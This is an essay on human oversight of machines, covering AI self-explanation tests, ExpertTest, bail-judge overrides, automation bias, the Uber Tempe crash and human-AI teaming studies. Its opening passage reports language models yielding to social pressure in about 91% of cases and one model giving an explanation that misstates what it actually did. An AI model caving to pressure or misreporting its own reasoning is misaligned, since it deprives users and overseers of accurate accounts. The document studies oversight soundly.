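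Wu tried the swap on fifteen models, calmly telling each that it had preferred the answer it had rejected. Nine almost never accepted this, and the other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of cases. Unlike the human participants, the models could reread the conversation. When the models' first answers gave only a choice without reasons, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, though six models still caught nearly every false claim. Social pressure was much more effective. When Wu correctly told the models what they had chosen but pressed them to change their minds, the median rate of giving in was about 91%. Questioning a machine is of limited use if it tends to agree with the questioner.

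The most useful test asks whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave 18 models questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and collected their answers and explanations. Other models then predicted each model's answer for a similar patient, with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

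(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, they gain 9 of a possible 30 points, and the score is 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanations also helped predictors more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even stronger ones. This suggests that models have some knowledge of themselves that an outside observer lacks.

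Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It let the car go straight on, and explained that it would avoid intervening when the numbers were equal. With the sexes swapped, it swerved into the men. Anyone relying on the stated principle would have predicted that it would let the car go straight on again.

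It is unclear whether bigger models explain themselves better. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit an input so that their own prediction would change, and found that each doubling in size raised the success rate by about 12 percentage points. Gains of that size cannot continue for long, since nine doublings would add more than 100 points. Mayne and colleagues found that explanations improved with size among smaller open models but found no clear trend among the leading commercial ones, which is consistent with the gains levelling off.

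The tests also have problems. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that asking a model to explain a prediction may change how it makes the prediction, much as listing reasons changed the students' ratings of jam. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that different measures of faithfulness rely on different assumptions and can give conflicting results. The prediction test avoids some of this difficulty because it can be run without knowing what happened inside the model.

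Mayne and colleagues' test would also work on people. A colleague could read a supervisor's reasons for one override and then predict the supervisor's decision in a similar case. The score, on the same scale, would be the improvement over predictions made without the reasons. The researchers tested only models, so their results cannot show whether a human expert would score above 37%.

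## Testing whether human judgement adds something

An expert's explanation is poor evidence that their intuition is sound, so it makes more sense to compare their decisions with what happened. In 1954, Meehl compared the accuracy of formulas and clinicians across about 20 studies of outcomes such as academic success and violence. According to Kahneman and Klein's *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the formulas were more accurate in almost every study, even though they used only some of the information that the clinicians had.

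*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled studies of human health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and clinicians did substantially better in 6% to 16%. The formulas' advantage held however experienced the clinicians were. Clinicians also did relatively worse when the evidence included an interview. This is a problem for the argument from context, because a clinician would learn about the broken leg in an interview.

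A hospital that had to choose between human judgement and a formula would usually do better with the formula. But an organisation that has a person supervising a machine can use both. It needs to know whether the person contributes anything the machine lacks, which it can't learn by comparing their accuracy.

### Less accurate but better informed

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, use a small model to show how an expert can lose to an algorithm and still have something to add. Suppose *Y* is how ill a patient will become, *X* is what the hospital's records show, and *U* is something the patient mentions to the doctor, such as taking blood thinners. Then

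*Y* = *X* + *U* + ε₁

where ε₁ is chance. The algorithm has only *X*, so its best forecast is *X*. The doctor has both facts but uses them crudely, noting only whether each is good or bad news:

*Ŷ* = sign(*X*) + sign(*U*) + ε₂

Here sign(*X*) is 1 if *X* is positive and −1 if it is negative, and ε₂ is the doctor's own inconsistency. Alur and colleagues cite a real example of such noise: a finding that judges in Louisiana gave longer juvenile sentences after the state university's football team unexpectedly lost.

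In the simulation, *X* ranges from −2 to 2, *U* ranges from −1 to 1, and both noise terms have a variance of 1. The algorithm's average squared error is 1.33 and the doctor's is 2.67. The best possible rescaling of the doctor's forecasts only reduces their error to 1.92.

A second doctor ignores *U* and forecasts sign(*X*) + ε₂. This doctor's average squared error is also 2.67, so accuracy alone doesn't distinguish the two doctors. But only the doctor who uses *U* can improve the algorithm. Adding a quarter of (*Ŷ* − sign(*X*)) to the algorithm's forecast lowers its error from 1.33 to about 1.21 when *Ŷ* is that doctor's forecast, and raises it to about 1.40 when *Ŷ* comes from the doctor who ignores *U*.

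### Swapping decisions within pairs

Real hospitals have no record of *U*, which is the whole difficulty. Alur and colleagues therefore devised a test, called ExpertTest, that needs only the facts available to the algorithm, the expert's decisions and the outcomes. It works like this:

1. Find pairs of cases with identical or nearly identical recorded facts.
2. Add up the expert's mistakes in these cases.
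3. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the expert's two decisions, so that each patient gets the decision meant for the other.
4. Add up the mistakes again, then repeat the coin tosses many times, say 1,000.
5. Work out how often the swapped decisions did better than the real ones, counting a tie as half.

The test gives roughly a p-value, the chance that the expert would do this well by luck if they had only the recorded facts to go on. Such an expert could not tell the two patients in a pair apart, so only chance would determine which of them got which decision. The hypothesis being tested is *Y* ⊥ *Ŷ* | *X*, which means that for patients with the same recorded facts *X*, the expert's decision *Ŷ* gives no further information about the outcome *Y*.

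Suppose a hospital has three pairs of patients. In each pair, one patient became seriously ill and the other did not, and the doctor admitted the right one every time. Each swap adds two mistakes, so the swapped decisions can match the doctor's accuracy only if all three coins come up tails and nothing is swapped. The probability of that is 1/2³, or 1/8, and counting the tie as half gives 1/16, or 6.25%. Even a perfect record on three pairs misses the usual 5% threshold. With ten pairs, the same calculation gives 1/2,048, or about 0.05%. If the doctor got two of the ten pairs wrong, the result would be about 3.3%, still below the threshold.

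Counting ties as half is a little generous. A doctor who guesses which patient in each pair to admit will get all three pairs right one time in eight, so 12.5% is arguably the fairer figure for three pairs. By that stricter count, two wrong pairs in ten gives 5.5%, which just misses the threshold.

A pair of patients is useful only if they had different outcomes and the doctor made different decisions about them, because otherwise swapping the decisions changes nothing. A hospital may therefore have to go through hundreds of pairs to get ten useful ones.

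### Patients with internal bleeding

Alur and colleagues tried the test on 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three American hospitals with acute gastrointestinal bleeding between 2014 and 2018. Doctors decided whether to admit each patient. Guidelines recommend the Glasgow-Blatchford score for this decision. The score runs from 0 to 23 and is calculated from nine facts, including blood pressure, haemoglobin and whether the patient fainted. It leaves out whether the patient takes blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely.

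A patient counted as needing admission if they had an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and came back within 30 days. About 42% met this definition. The table compares the doctors with rules that admit everyone above a certain score.

| Who gets a bed | Patients admitted | Correct decisions | Admitted, of those who needed it | Sent home, of those who did not |
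|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' choice | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 0 | 88% | 53% | 99% | 19% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

Alur and colleagues think the score is arguably more accurate than the doctors, but that depends on which mistakes matter. The score-based rule that makes the most correct decisions would send home 27% of the patients who needed a bed, which no hospital would accept. If a hospital must admit 99% of the patients who need a bed, the doctors do slightly better, since they sent home 24% of the patients who could leave, against 19% for the rule. But a hospital that accepted 98% could use the score to send home a third of the patients who could leave.

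ExpertTest gave a clearer result. The p-value was 0.061 with 100 pairs of patients, 0.003 with 250 pairs, and below 0.001 with 500 or more. In all the tests with up to 1,000 pairs, the two patients in each pair matched exactly on all nine facts as the score codes them, so the doctors were evidently using something beyond those coded values.

The result also holds no matter how much worse it is to send a sick patient home than to admit someone needlessly, because every swap that changes the number of mistakes adds or removes one of each kind.

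Human judgement can add little even when the p-value is tiny. In the test with 1,000 pairs, a swap would have made things worse in 42 pairs and better in two. The other 956 pairs contained no information about the doctors' skill. The evidence that the doctors knew something extra is strong, but they visibly used that knowledge to separate similar patients in only about 4% of the pairs.

The test also cannot show what the doctors knew. It might have been an intuition about how a patient looked, or the blood thinners, which the hospital could add to the form. A pass means that no algorithm limited to those nine facts could capture everything the doctors used, but an algorithm with fifty facts might. A skilled expert may still fail the test if there are too few useful pairs to detect the skill, and close pairs become rare when each case has many recorded facts.

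A decision can also change the outcome it is supposed to predict. A patient who is admitted can have a procedure that counts as needing admission, while an identical patient sent home might bleed a little more and recover. This would make the doctors look like better forecasters than they were. Alur and colleagues point out that a specialist, not the emergency doctor, usually decided on the procedure, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. They also could not track patients who later went to a hospital outside the system.

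### Advisers who act on what they know

An adviser who warns a student about falling grades is trying to prevent the outcome they predict. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) adapted ExpertTest to this kind of decision. It used records from Georgia State University, where a few specially trained advisers received computer alerts about students at risk and chose how to respond. The records covered 424 students, 3,507 meetings and 20 types of action, such as recommending a schedule or suggesting career counselling.

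The researchers paired similar students and swapped their advisers' actions. After a correction for running many tests, five of the 20 types had a significant connection with an outcome at the 5% level, four with high grades and one with enrolling for the next term. All the corrected p-values were at least 0.039. Actions in a student's first year showed no significant connection with whether the student had graduated or was still enrolled after four years.

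Three of the five actions predicted lower grades. The advisers may have spotted students who were in trouble and helped them, or the actions may have done harm. Schechtman and colleagues prove that records of this kind cannot distinguish these explanations without further assumptions, because two different sets of causes can produce exactly the same data. They therefore also read the advisers' notes. In one case, an adviser built a timetable from nearby classrooms for a student who had a medical condition and could not walk far, a step that no enrolment form would have prompted.

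Schechtman and colleagues estimate that about two thirds of the advisers' actions were potentially "expertly targeted". This estimate is too high because it counts every use of the five types of action that passed, including uses that may have been routine. They also matched students on the current semester and on facts from the time of enrolment, but not on last term's grades. An adviser could therefore have passed just by looking up those grades, which a computer can also do.

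In a randomised trial, the advising programme raised the graduation rate at Georgia State by 7% after six years. But ten other institutions ran the same trial and none found a significant benefit, so adopting the programme was not enough to reproduce whatever the advisers at Georgia State contributed.

### Overrides in bail decisions

Judges who set bail decide which defendants go home before trial and which wait in jail. These decisions are useful to researchers because there are many of them and their aim is fairly narrow. But researchers can only observe whether released defendants skip court dates or commit new crimes, not what jailed defendants would have done if released.

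In 2018 Jon Kleinberg and colleagues found a way round this in data from New York City, where the judge a defendant got was largely a matter of chance. Lenient judges release many people whom stricter judges would jail, and their cases show how such people behave. Kleinberg and colleagues took the defendants whom lenient judges had released and had an algorithm choose more of them to jail, riskiest first, until it had jailed as many as the stricter judges did. The algorithm's extra jailings would have prevented 75.8% more crime than the stricter judges' did. ("Crime" here mostly meant failing to appear in court.)

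They also estimated that crime would fall by between 14.4% and 24.7% if the algorithm ranked every defendant and jailed the same share as the judges. The lower figure assumes the worst case for the algorithm, in which every defendant the judges jailed would have committed a crime if released.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who received an algorithm's advice and could override it. These judges were in a position much closer to that of someone supervising a machine than judges who decide without an algorithm. The data covered 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States between 2016 and 2020. The algorithm recommended jail for about 16% of defendants. Judges overrode 54% of the recommendations to jail and 12% of the recommendations to release. Overall, they overrode 18% of recommendations.

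Some judges override an algorithm only because they are stricter or more lenient than its designers. To set this aside, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 85% of defendants, the comparison was with releasing the 85% who had the lowest risk scores. The effect of the judge's discretion is then

Δ = *M*(judge) − *M*(algorithm)

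where *M* is the share of released defendants who missed court or were under arrest again before their case ended. A positive Δ means that the overrides made things worse.

The algorithm would have released some people whom the judges jailed, so *M*(algorithm) has to be estimated. For each risk cut-off, Angelova and colleagues took the defendants the algorithm would release and plotted the judges' misconduct rates against the share of these defendants they released. They then extended the line to the point where a judge releases all of them. This works because chance largely determined which judge a defendant got, and because many of the judges already released nearly all of these defendants.

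On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. An estimated 69% did worse than they would have by picking defendants at random. The 90% and 10% figures were unchanged when Angelova and colleagues published the study in the Review of Economic Studies in 2025.

The 69% figure is the least certain. Its standard error is 14 percentage points, so the true share of judges could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly all. A rough calculation shows why. The judges released 83% of defendants, of whom 15.9% misbehaved, and the estimated rate if everybody were released is 14.7%. Together, these figures imply that only about 9% of the jailed defendants would have misbehaved, which means that the judges jailed the safer people. But if the 14.7% estimate is off by one point,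 the 9% is off by about six. The judges may have done no worse than chance, but even that would be little reason to rely on their judgement.

These judges had little context, so the result may not apply to people who know a case well. They generally made up their minds from a written report before the hearing, which took place by video, usually lasted less than five minutes and seldom included a question to the defendant. But many people who supervise machines also work from a summary on a screen and have little time. The judges' report also contained facts that the algorithm left out, such as whether the defendant was homeless and what a pretrial officer had noted, and most of the judges used such facts badly.

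### What the better judges did differently

Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into those likely to do worse than the algorithm and those with a better chance of beating it. The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants who looked similar on paper. Years of experience made no detectable difference. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

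The better judges seem to differ from the weaker ones in how they used facts that the algorithm did not have. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug problems and money, while the weaker judges put far more weight on demographic facts such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted to vivid events. After another defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they jailed more low-risk people, with no detectable improvement in results.

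Luck does not explain all of this, because judges who did well in the first half of the period tended to do well in the second, with a correlation of 0.64 after correcting for noise. But the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to reliably identify the best, so a court could not just let the top six keep their power to override. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, treats the findings about the better judges as suggestive because there were only 62 judges in all.

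*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) argues that an override is easiest to justify when the data contain an error or the case is unusual. An override rate of 18% looks high for that purpose. The paper also reports that Mandeep Dhami and Peter Ayton found in 2001 that simple decision trees with a few cues could accurately model bail decisions in the UK. If a few recorded cues account for most of what a judge does, sensitivity to the individual case cannot account for much.

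Some overrides have more to do with blame than with information. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then soon returned to normal. Misconduct hardly changed, which is slightly at odds with the finding that most overrides do harm, since fewer overrides should then have reduced misconduct. But the change affected only high-risk defendants for a short time, so any improvement could have been too small to see.

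Outside the courts, the evidence on overrides is mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite a study in which hiring managers who often overruled a test's recommendations hired worse employees. They also cite one in which doctors and their close relatives followed medication guidelines less than other patients did, perhaps because they knew more.

### When intuition deserves trust

The psychologists Gary Klein and Daniel Kahneman expected to disagree when they wrote an article together, since Klein had studied fire commanders whose hunches were often right and Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting hunches that were wrong. They found that they mostly agreed. They concluded that an intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for cues to predict what happens next, and the person must have had a good opportunity to learn those regularities through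 long practice with prompt, clear feedback.

A person's confidence is not one of the conditions for trusting their judgement. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, and felt strongly that he knew each one and how they would turn out. Statistics from the officer school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, but he felt just as strongly afterwards that he knew each candidate.

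Firefighting meets both conditions fairly well. Fire obeys physics, so heat, sound and smoke are real clues to where it is burning. A commander who misreads them usually finds out within minutes, and a busy commander sees hundreds of fires over twenty years. This provides plenty of feedback, although a crew that leaves a building may never learn whether the floor would have held.

A stock picker gets feedback even faster, because prices change every second. But other investors have already acted on any obvious clue, so the price reflects it and what happens next is mostly noise. A skilled picker who beats the market with 52% of choices would need to make about 2,500 independent choices before the expected lead over a coin-tosser reached two standard deviations. Until then, the picker would be learning from wins and losses that were mostly luck.

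The supervisor of a fleet of driverless vehicles has a different problem, which is too little practice. The vehicles may fail in fairly regular ways, for example whenever low sun shines into a camera, so there could be patterns to learn. But suppose that a vehicle needs help once in 10,000 hours, and that the supervisor watches ten vehicles for 1,600 hours a year. In those 16,000 vehicle-hours, the supervisor would see between one and two real failures, probably of different kinds, and at that rate would still be a beginner after a decade.

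The supervisor also learns very little from intervening. If they stop a vehicle and nothing bad happens, they may have prevented a crash, or the vehicle may have been about to brake anyway. As with the jailed defendants, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. Suppose the supervisor catches 90% of the real failures but also stops a vehicle needlessly once in every 1,000 hours. That comes to about 17 interventions a year, of which only one or two (about one in twelve) are necessary. All 17 end with a vehicle standing safely at the side of the road, so the supervisor could easily come to trust their instinct too much.

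The same lack of feedback may explain much of experts' poor record against formulas. According to the course notes *Expertise*, most of the fields where Meehl and others found that formulas did better than experts lack one of Kahneman and Klein's conditions. Recruiters rarely see how the people they rejected would have done, and judges do not promptly learn how their parole decisions turned out. Lack of feedback would also explain why experience made no detectable difference to the bail judges.

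### What an organisation would have to record

An organisation that wants to test its own overrides has to log both the overrides and similar cases in which the supervisor left the machine alone, because each test compares the two. For every case, the log should include the data the machine had at the time, the software version, the machine's recommendation, who was supervising, what they did and when, and the outcome, judged by a definition fixed beforehand.

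Tests of whether human judgement adds something are easy to get wrong. Schechtman and colleagues could not obtain the historical risk predictions for the Georgia State students, so they could test whether the advisers' actions reflected information beyond the enrolment data, but not how the advisers had responded to the alerts. One adviser had also filled in the records inconsistently, so the researchers had to rerun the tests without that adviser's students. The form used for the records was sensible, with a fixed list of actions and an optional comment. The comments helped identify facts that the computer lacked, though they are not proof of why an adviser acted.

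The log also needs to show whether the supervisor decided before or after seeing the machine's recommendation. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Recommendations to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. In a randomised trial elsewhere, giving judges a risk score had little overall effect on their decisions or on how defendants behaved, according to *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026). An organisation therefore can't assume it knows how much the advice matters. In a random sample of cases, it could ask supervisors to commit to a judgement before showing them the machine's recommendation.

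Cases should also be assigned to supervisors at random, as they largely were in the bail studies. If the most experienced person always takes the hardest cases, their overrides will look worse than they are.

Outcomes are hardest to record after an override, because the machine's choice is never carried out. Where a mistake would do little harm, the organisation can carry out some of the overridden choices anyway. When a supervisor in a river search dismisses a detection, the software could still send a drone to look in one case out of ten, chosen at random, which would use a few minutes of battery. This would be too dangerous with a car heading for a pedestrian, but engineers can rerun the recorded scene in a simulator to see whether the car would have stopped.

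The number of cases needed depends heavily on how good the supervisor is. Suppose the machine is wrong in 1% of cases and the supervisor overrides it in 1%. If the overrides are guesses, only about four pairs in 10,000 will be useful for ExpertTest, so getting ten useful pairs would take about 50,000 cases. If every override is correct, about 200 pairs in 10,000 will be useful, and 1,000 cases are enough.

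The driverless fleet has one failure in 10,000 hours, so even a perfect supervisor would need about 100,000 vehicle-hours, or six years of work, to produce ten useful pairs. Companies that use the same software could pool their logs to collect these pairs sooner. They could also test supervisors in a simulator, where designers can make failures as common as they like but can include only the kinds of failure they have thought of.

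## How supervising a machine changes human judgement

A log of overrides shows how good a supervisor's judgement is now, but supervising the machine can make that judgement worse. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about industrial control rooms, gives the classic account of how this happens.

Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who mostly watches the machine and takes over when it fails. Taking over requires more skill than running the plant normally, because something has already gone wrong, but an operator who only watches gets no practice. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few well-judged adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct back and forth. After a long time only watching, the expert may overshoot too, and then cannot easily tell whether the fault or their own overcorrection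 is making a gauge swing.

The operator also loses track of what the plant is doing. Bainbridge mentions that operators who ran a process by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who takes over when an alarm sounds doesn't have that time.

Another irony is that a company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator does, then asks the operator to check those decisions. Bainbridge calls this an "impossible task". It is close to impossible if both have the same information and the computer is better at using it. But the supervisor of a river search who knows that volunteers are on the bank can correct the software without being better at reading images.

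Bainbridge's final irony is that the most reliable machines may need the most highly trained operators, because these machines fail too rarely for anyone to learn on the job. She also worried that the first automated plants depended on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would lack that practice.

### Four things that go wrong

Much of this was reasoning supported by a few studies. One of the most important experiments was already decades old, and later experiments have tested the main steps of the reasoning.

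During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators missed submarines late in their watch. The psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved round a blank clock face in small jumps, one per second. Twelve times in each half-hour it made a double jump, which they had to report. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour, 26% in the second and 28% in the last half-hour of a two-hour session. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the 75 years of research that followed. One question in that research is whether tired watchers become worse at seeing the signal or just more reluctant to report it.

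Bainbridge cites Mackworth for the claim that nobody can watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. That is too strong, because people in Mackworth's experiment still caught almost three quarters of the signals in the last half-hour. But they had 24 signals an hour to keep them alert, while the supervisor of a driverless fleet might see one or two real failures a year.

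Besides getting bored, people can overlook a machine's failures when its reliability is steady and they have other tasks to do. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, a 1993 study by Raja Parasuraman and colleagues, 40 people steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automatic system looked for faults. The system caught the same share of faults throughout for some of them, while for others its reliability switched between high and low every ten minutes. People with the changeable system noticed 82% of the faults it missed, compared with 33% for people with the steady one. In a second experiment, people whose only task was to watch the gauges noticed nearly all the faults the system missed.

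These people were busy, and it made some sense for them to watch a system less closely after it had behaved predictably. The trouble is that designers want systems to behave predictably, and companies like to give the people supervising them other work.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published a study of 80 students using a simple flight simulator. All the students had gauges that were always right, and half also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to mention a problem, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the gauges. When the aid gave an instruction that the gauges showed to be wrong, students followed it about 65% of the time.

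Professional pilots do this too. In a related simulator study from 1998, an automated message falsely reported an engine fire, and all 21 pilots who received it shut the engine down, although the other instruments showed nothing wrong. Acting quickly on a fire warning may be sensible, but about two thirds of the pilots later remembered at least one other sign of fire that had not been there. They believed they had checked, so asking them afterwards would not have revealed the problem.

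To measure how long people need to make sense of a road, Zhenji Lu, Xander Coster and Joost de Winter (2017) showed 34 people animated traffic clips lasting between 1 and 20 seconds, then asked them to place the surrounding cars on a plan and estimate their speeds. People placed the cars more accurately as the clips got longer, up to about 7 to 12 seconds, and their speed estimates were still improving at 20 seconds. A driver can take the wheel much sooner than that, but may not yet know which way to steer. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* describes the same difficulty in supervisors generally, who may struggle to find the source of a failure and choose the right response.

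Doctors who use AI may become worse at working without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied bowel examinations at clinics in Poland that had introduced software to highlight possible precancerous growths on the screen. They compared more than 1,400 examinations done without AI, some before the software arrived and some in the months after. According to HMP Global Learning Network, the share in which doctors found a growth fell from 28.4% before the software was introduced to 22.4% afterward.

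The confidence interval runs from a drop of 1.6 percentage points to a drop of 10.5, so the size of the effect is quite uncertain. The study was also observational. It adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the patients examined without AI after its introduction may have differed in other ways, or the doctors may have been busier. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial, gives a reassuring interpretation of a study by Okumura and colleagues at a centre where only some rooms had the software.

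Even if the drop is real, the doctors may just have become used to the software pointing things out and searched less carefully without it, in which case "deskilling" is the wrong word. They were experienced, and a few months seems a short time to forget what a growth looks like. Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, told Fortune that he was surprised by the result and suspected over-reliance on AI (Rogelberg, 2025). The difference matters in practice because doctors who have only stopped searching carefully could start again without the retraining that a lost skill requires.

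### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the crash and worked out what happened in the last few seconds.

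| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 | Vasquez looks down |
| 5.6 | The car's radar detects Herzberg, and the software labels her a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.6 | The label changes several times between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle" |
| 1.5 | The software finds her partly in the car's lane and plans to steer round her |
| 1.2 | It finds her directly in the car's path and begins a one-second pause before acting |
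| About 1 | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | The pause ends, the car begins to slow and an alarm sounds |
| 0.02 | Vasquez takes the wheel |

Each time the label changed, the software discarded its record of Herzberg's movements, so it kept failing to predict that she would walk into the lane. Engineers had added the pause to stop the car from braking hard at false alarms. They expected the safety driver to deal with a real emergency, but the software gave no warning until the pause was over. At about 40 miles an hour, a car covers less than four metres in 0.2 seconds.

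Uber also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the accident with that braking on, and the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them.

Vasquez had a television programme streaming on her phone and had spent about a third of the trip looking down. She said she was only listening to it. The investigators gave her failure to watch the road as the immediate cause, but they also blamed Uber for assessing the risks poorly, supervising its drivers weakly and doing too little to prevent the complacency that automation produces. A few months earlier, the company had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. It had cameras pointed at its drivers but seldom reviewed the recordings.

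In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. In 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

This is close to what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", an operator who takes the blame when a system they barely controlled fails. The name comes from the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish's main examples were the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France flight 447.

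Vasquez fits this description only in part. She had a brake pedal and full authority to use it, and the Tempe police concluded that an attentive driver could have avoided the crash. She didn't have to stream television, however dull it was to watch the road for hours. Still, given Mackworth's and Parasuraman's findings, a company that puts one person in a car that nearly always drives well can be confident that some of its drivers will stop watching, though it can't know which ones. Only Vasquez ended up with a criminal record. One can accept her conviction and still think that Uber made it likely that some driver would be looking down at the wrong moment.

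### When review adds errors

Vasquez failed to intervene, but a reviewer can also do harm by intervening too often. This harm is easy to overlook because each needless reversal looks like caution.

Suppose a machine makes 10,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 1% of them wrong. A reviewer checks them all, catches 60% of the errors and wrongly reverses 3% of the correct decisions. The reviewer cuts the machine's 100 errors to 40 but adds 297 new ones among the 9,900 correct decisions, so the total more than triples to 337.

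If *e* is the machine's error rate, *c* the share of errors the reviewer catches and *f* the share of correct decisions they wrongly reverse, the error rate after review is

*e*(1 − *c*) + *f*(1 − *e*)

Review reduces errors only if this is less than *e*, which means that *ce* must be greater than *f*(1 − *e*). The two are equal when

*e* = *f* / (*c* + *f*) = 0.03 / 0.63 ≈ 4.8%

This reviewer therefore helps a machine that is wrong more than 4.8% of the time and harms a better one.

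| Machine's error rate | Errors without review | Errors with review |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 670 |
| 4.8% | 476 | 476 |
| 1% | 100 | 337 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 304 |

If a system gets 1% of its decisions wrong, a reviewer who catches 60% of those errors fixes about six decisions in every thousand. The review is useful only if the reviewer wrongly reverses fewer correct decisions than that.

But counting errors gives them all equal weight, when some are often much worse than others. A drone that lands unnecessarily delays the team by a few minutes, while one that flies into a power line could kill someone. The reviewer above prevents 60 missed failures but causes 297 needless stops, or about five stops for each failure. Leaving aside the reviewer's wages, the review is therefore worth having if a missed failure is more than five times as bad as a needless stop.

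Suppose a missed failure does 100 times as much harm as a needless stop. Without review, the 100 failures do as much harm as 10,000 needless stops. With review, 40 missed failures and 297 needless stops do as much harm as 4,297 needless stops. The break-even error rate drops from 4.8% to 0.05%, so the same reviewer is worth having even if the machine fails only once in 1,000 decisions. This is a strong argument for giving people a stop button in dangerous work. It doesn't apply to decisions about bail or loans, where a wrong reversal in either direction can seriously harm someone.

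The calculation also assumes that the reviewer performs equally well however rare the errors are. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) had people search cluttered pictures for a tool, much as airport staff search luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one and 30% when only 1% did. As a machine improves, its reviewer will therefore probably catch a smaller share of its mistakes. The reviewer may also raise fewer false alarms, since people are more willing to decide that nothing is there when they expect to find nothing. An organisation would have to measure how often its own reviewers miss errors and raise false alarms when errors are about as rare as they are in real use.

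### Experiments with people, machines and both

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023 and provided 370 comparisons. Vaccaro and colleagues expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

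People working with AI did considerably better than people working alone (*g* = 0.64), but the combination did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.23). On average, then, the experiments found no complementarity, where a person and a machine together do better than either alone.

The *g* was −0.27 for tasks that involved choosing between fixed options and +0.19 for tasks that involved creating something, such as text or an image. Only 34 comparisons involved creation tasks, and the gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

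The biggest difference depended on who was better to begin with. When people did better than the AI, the combination beat both, with a *g* of 0.46. When the AI did better, adding a person made things worse, with a *g* of −0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues give an example from a study by Ángel Cabrera and colleagues, which used the same design for several tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
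|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own answer over the machine's. People who can barely tell a fake review from a real one have no good way to decide when the AI is wrong. This weakens the case for using people as a check on machines that outperform them. However, in most of these experiments a person made every final decision, which is different from watching a machine and occasionally stopping it.

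In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), people working with generative AI did better on average than people alone (*g* = 0.53), but worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.35). The analysis covers 420 papers and 1,955 comparisons, with almost no overlap with the same researchers' earlier analysis. That earlier work had given some reason to think the problem was fading, since it found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes.

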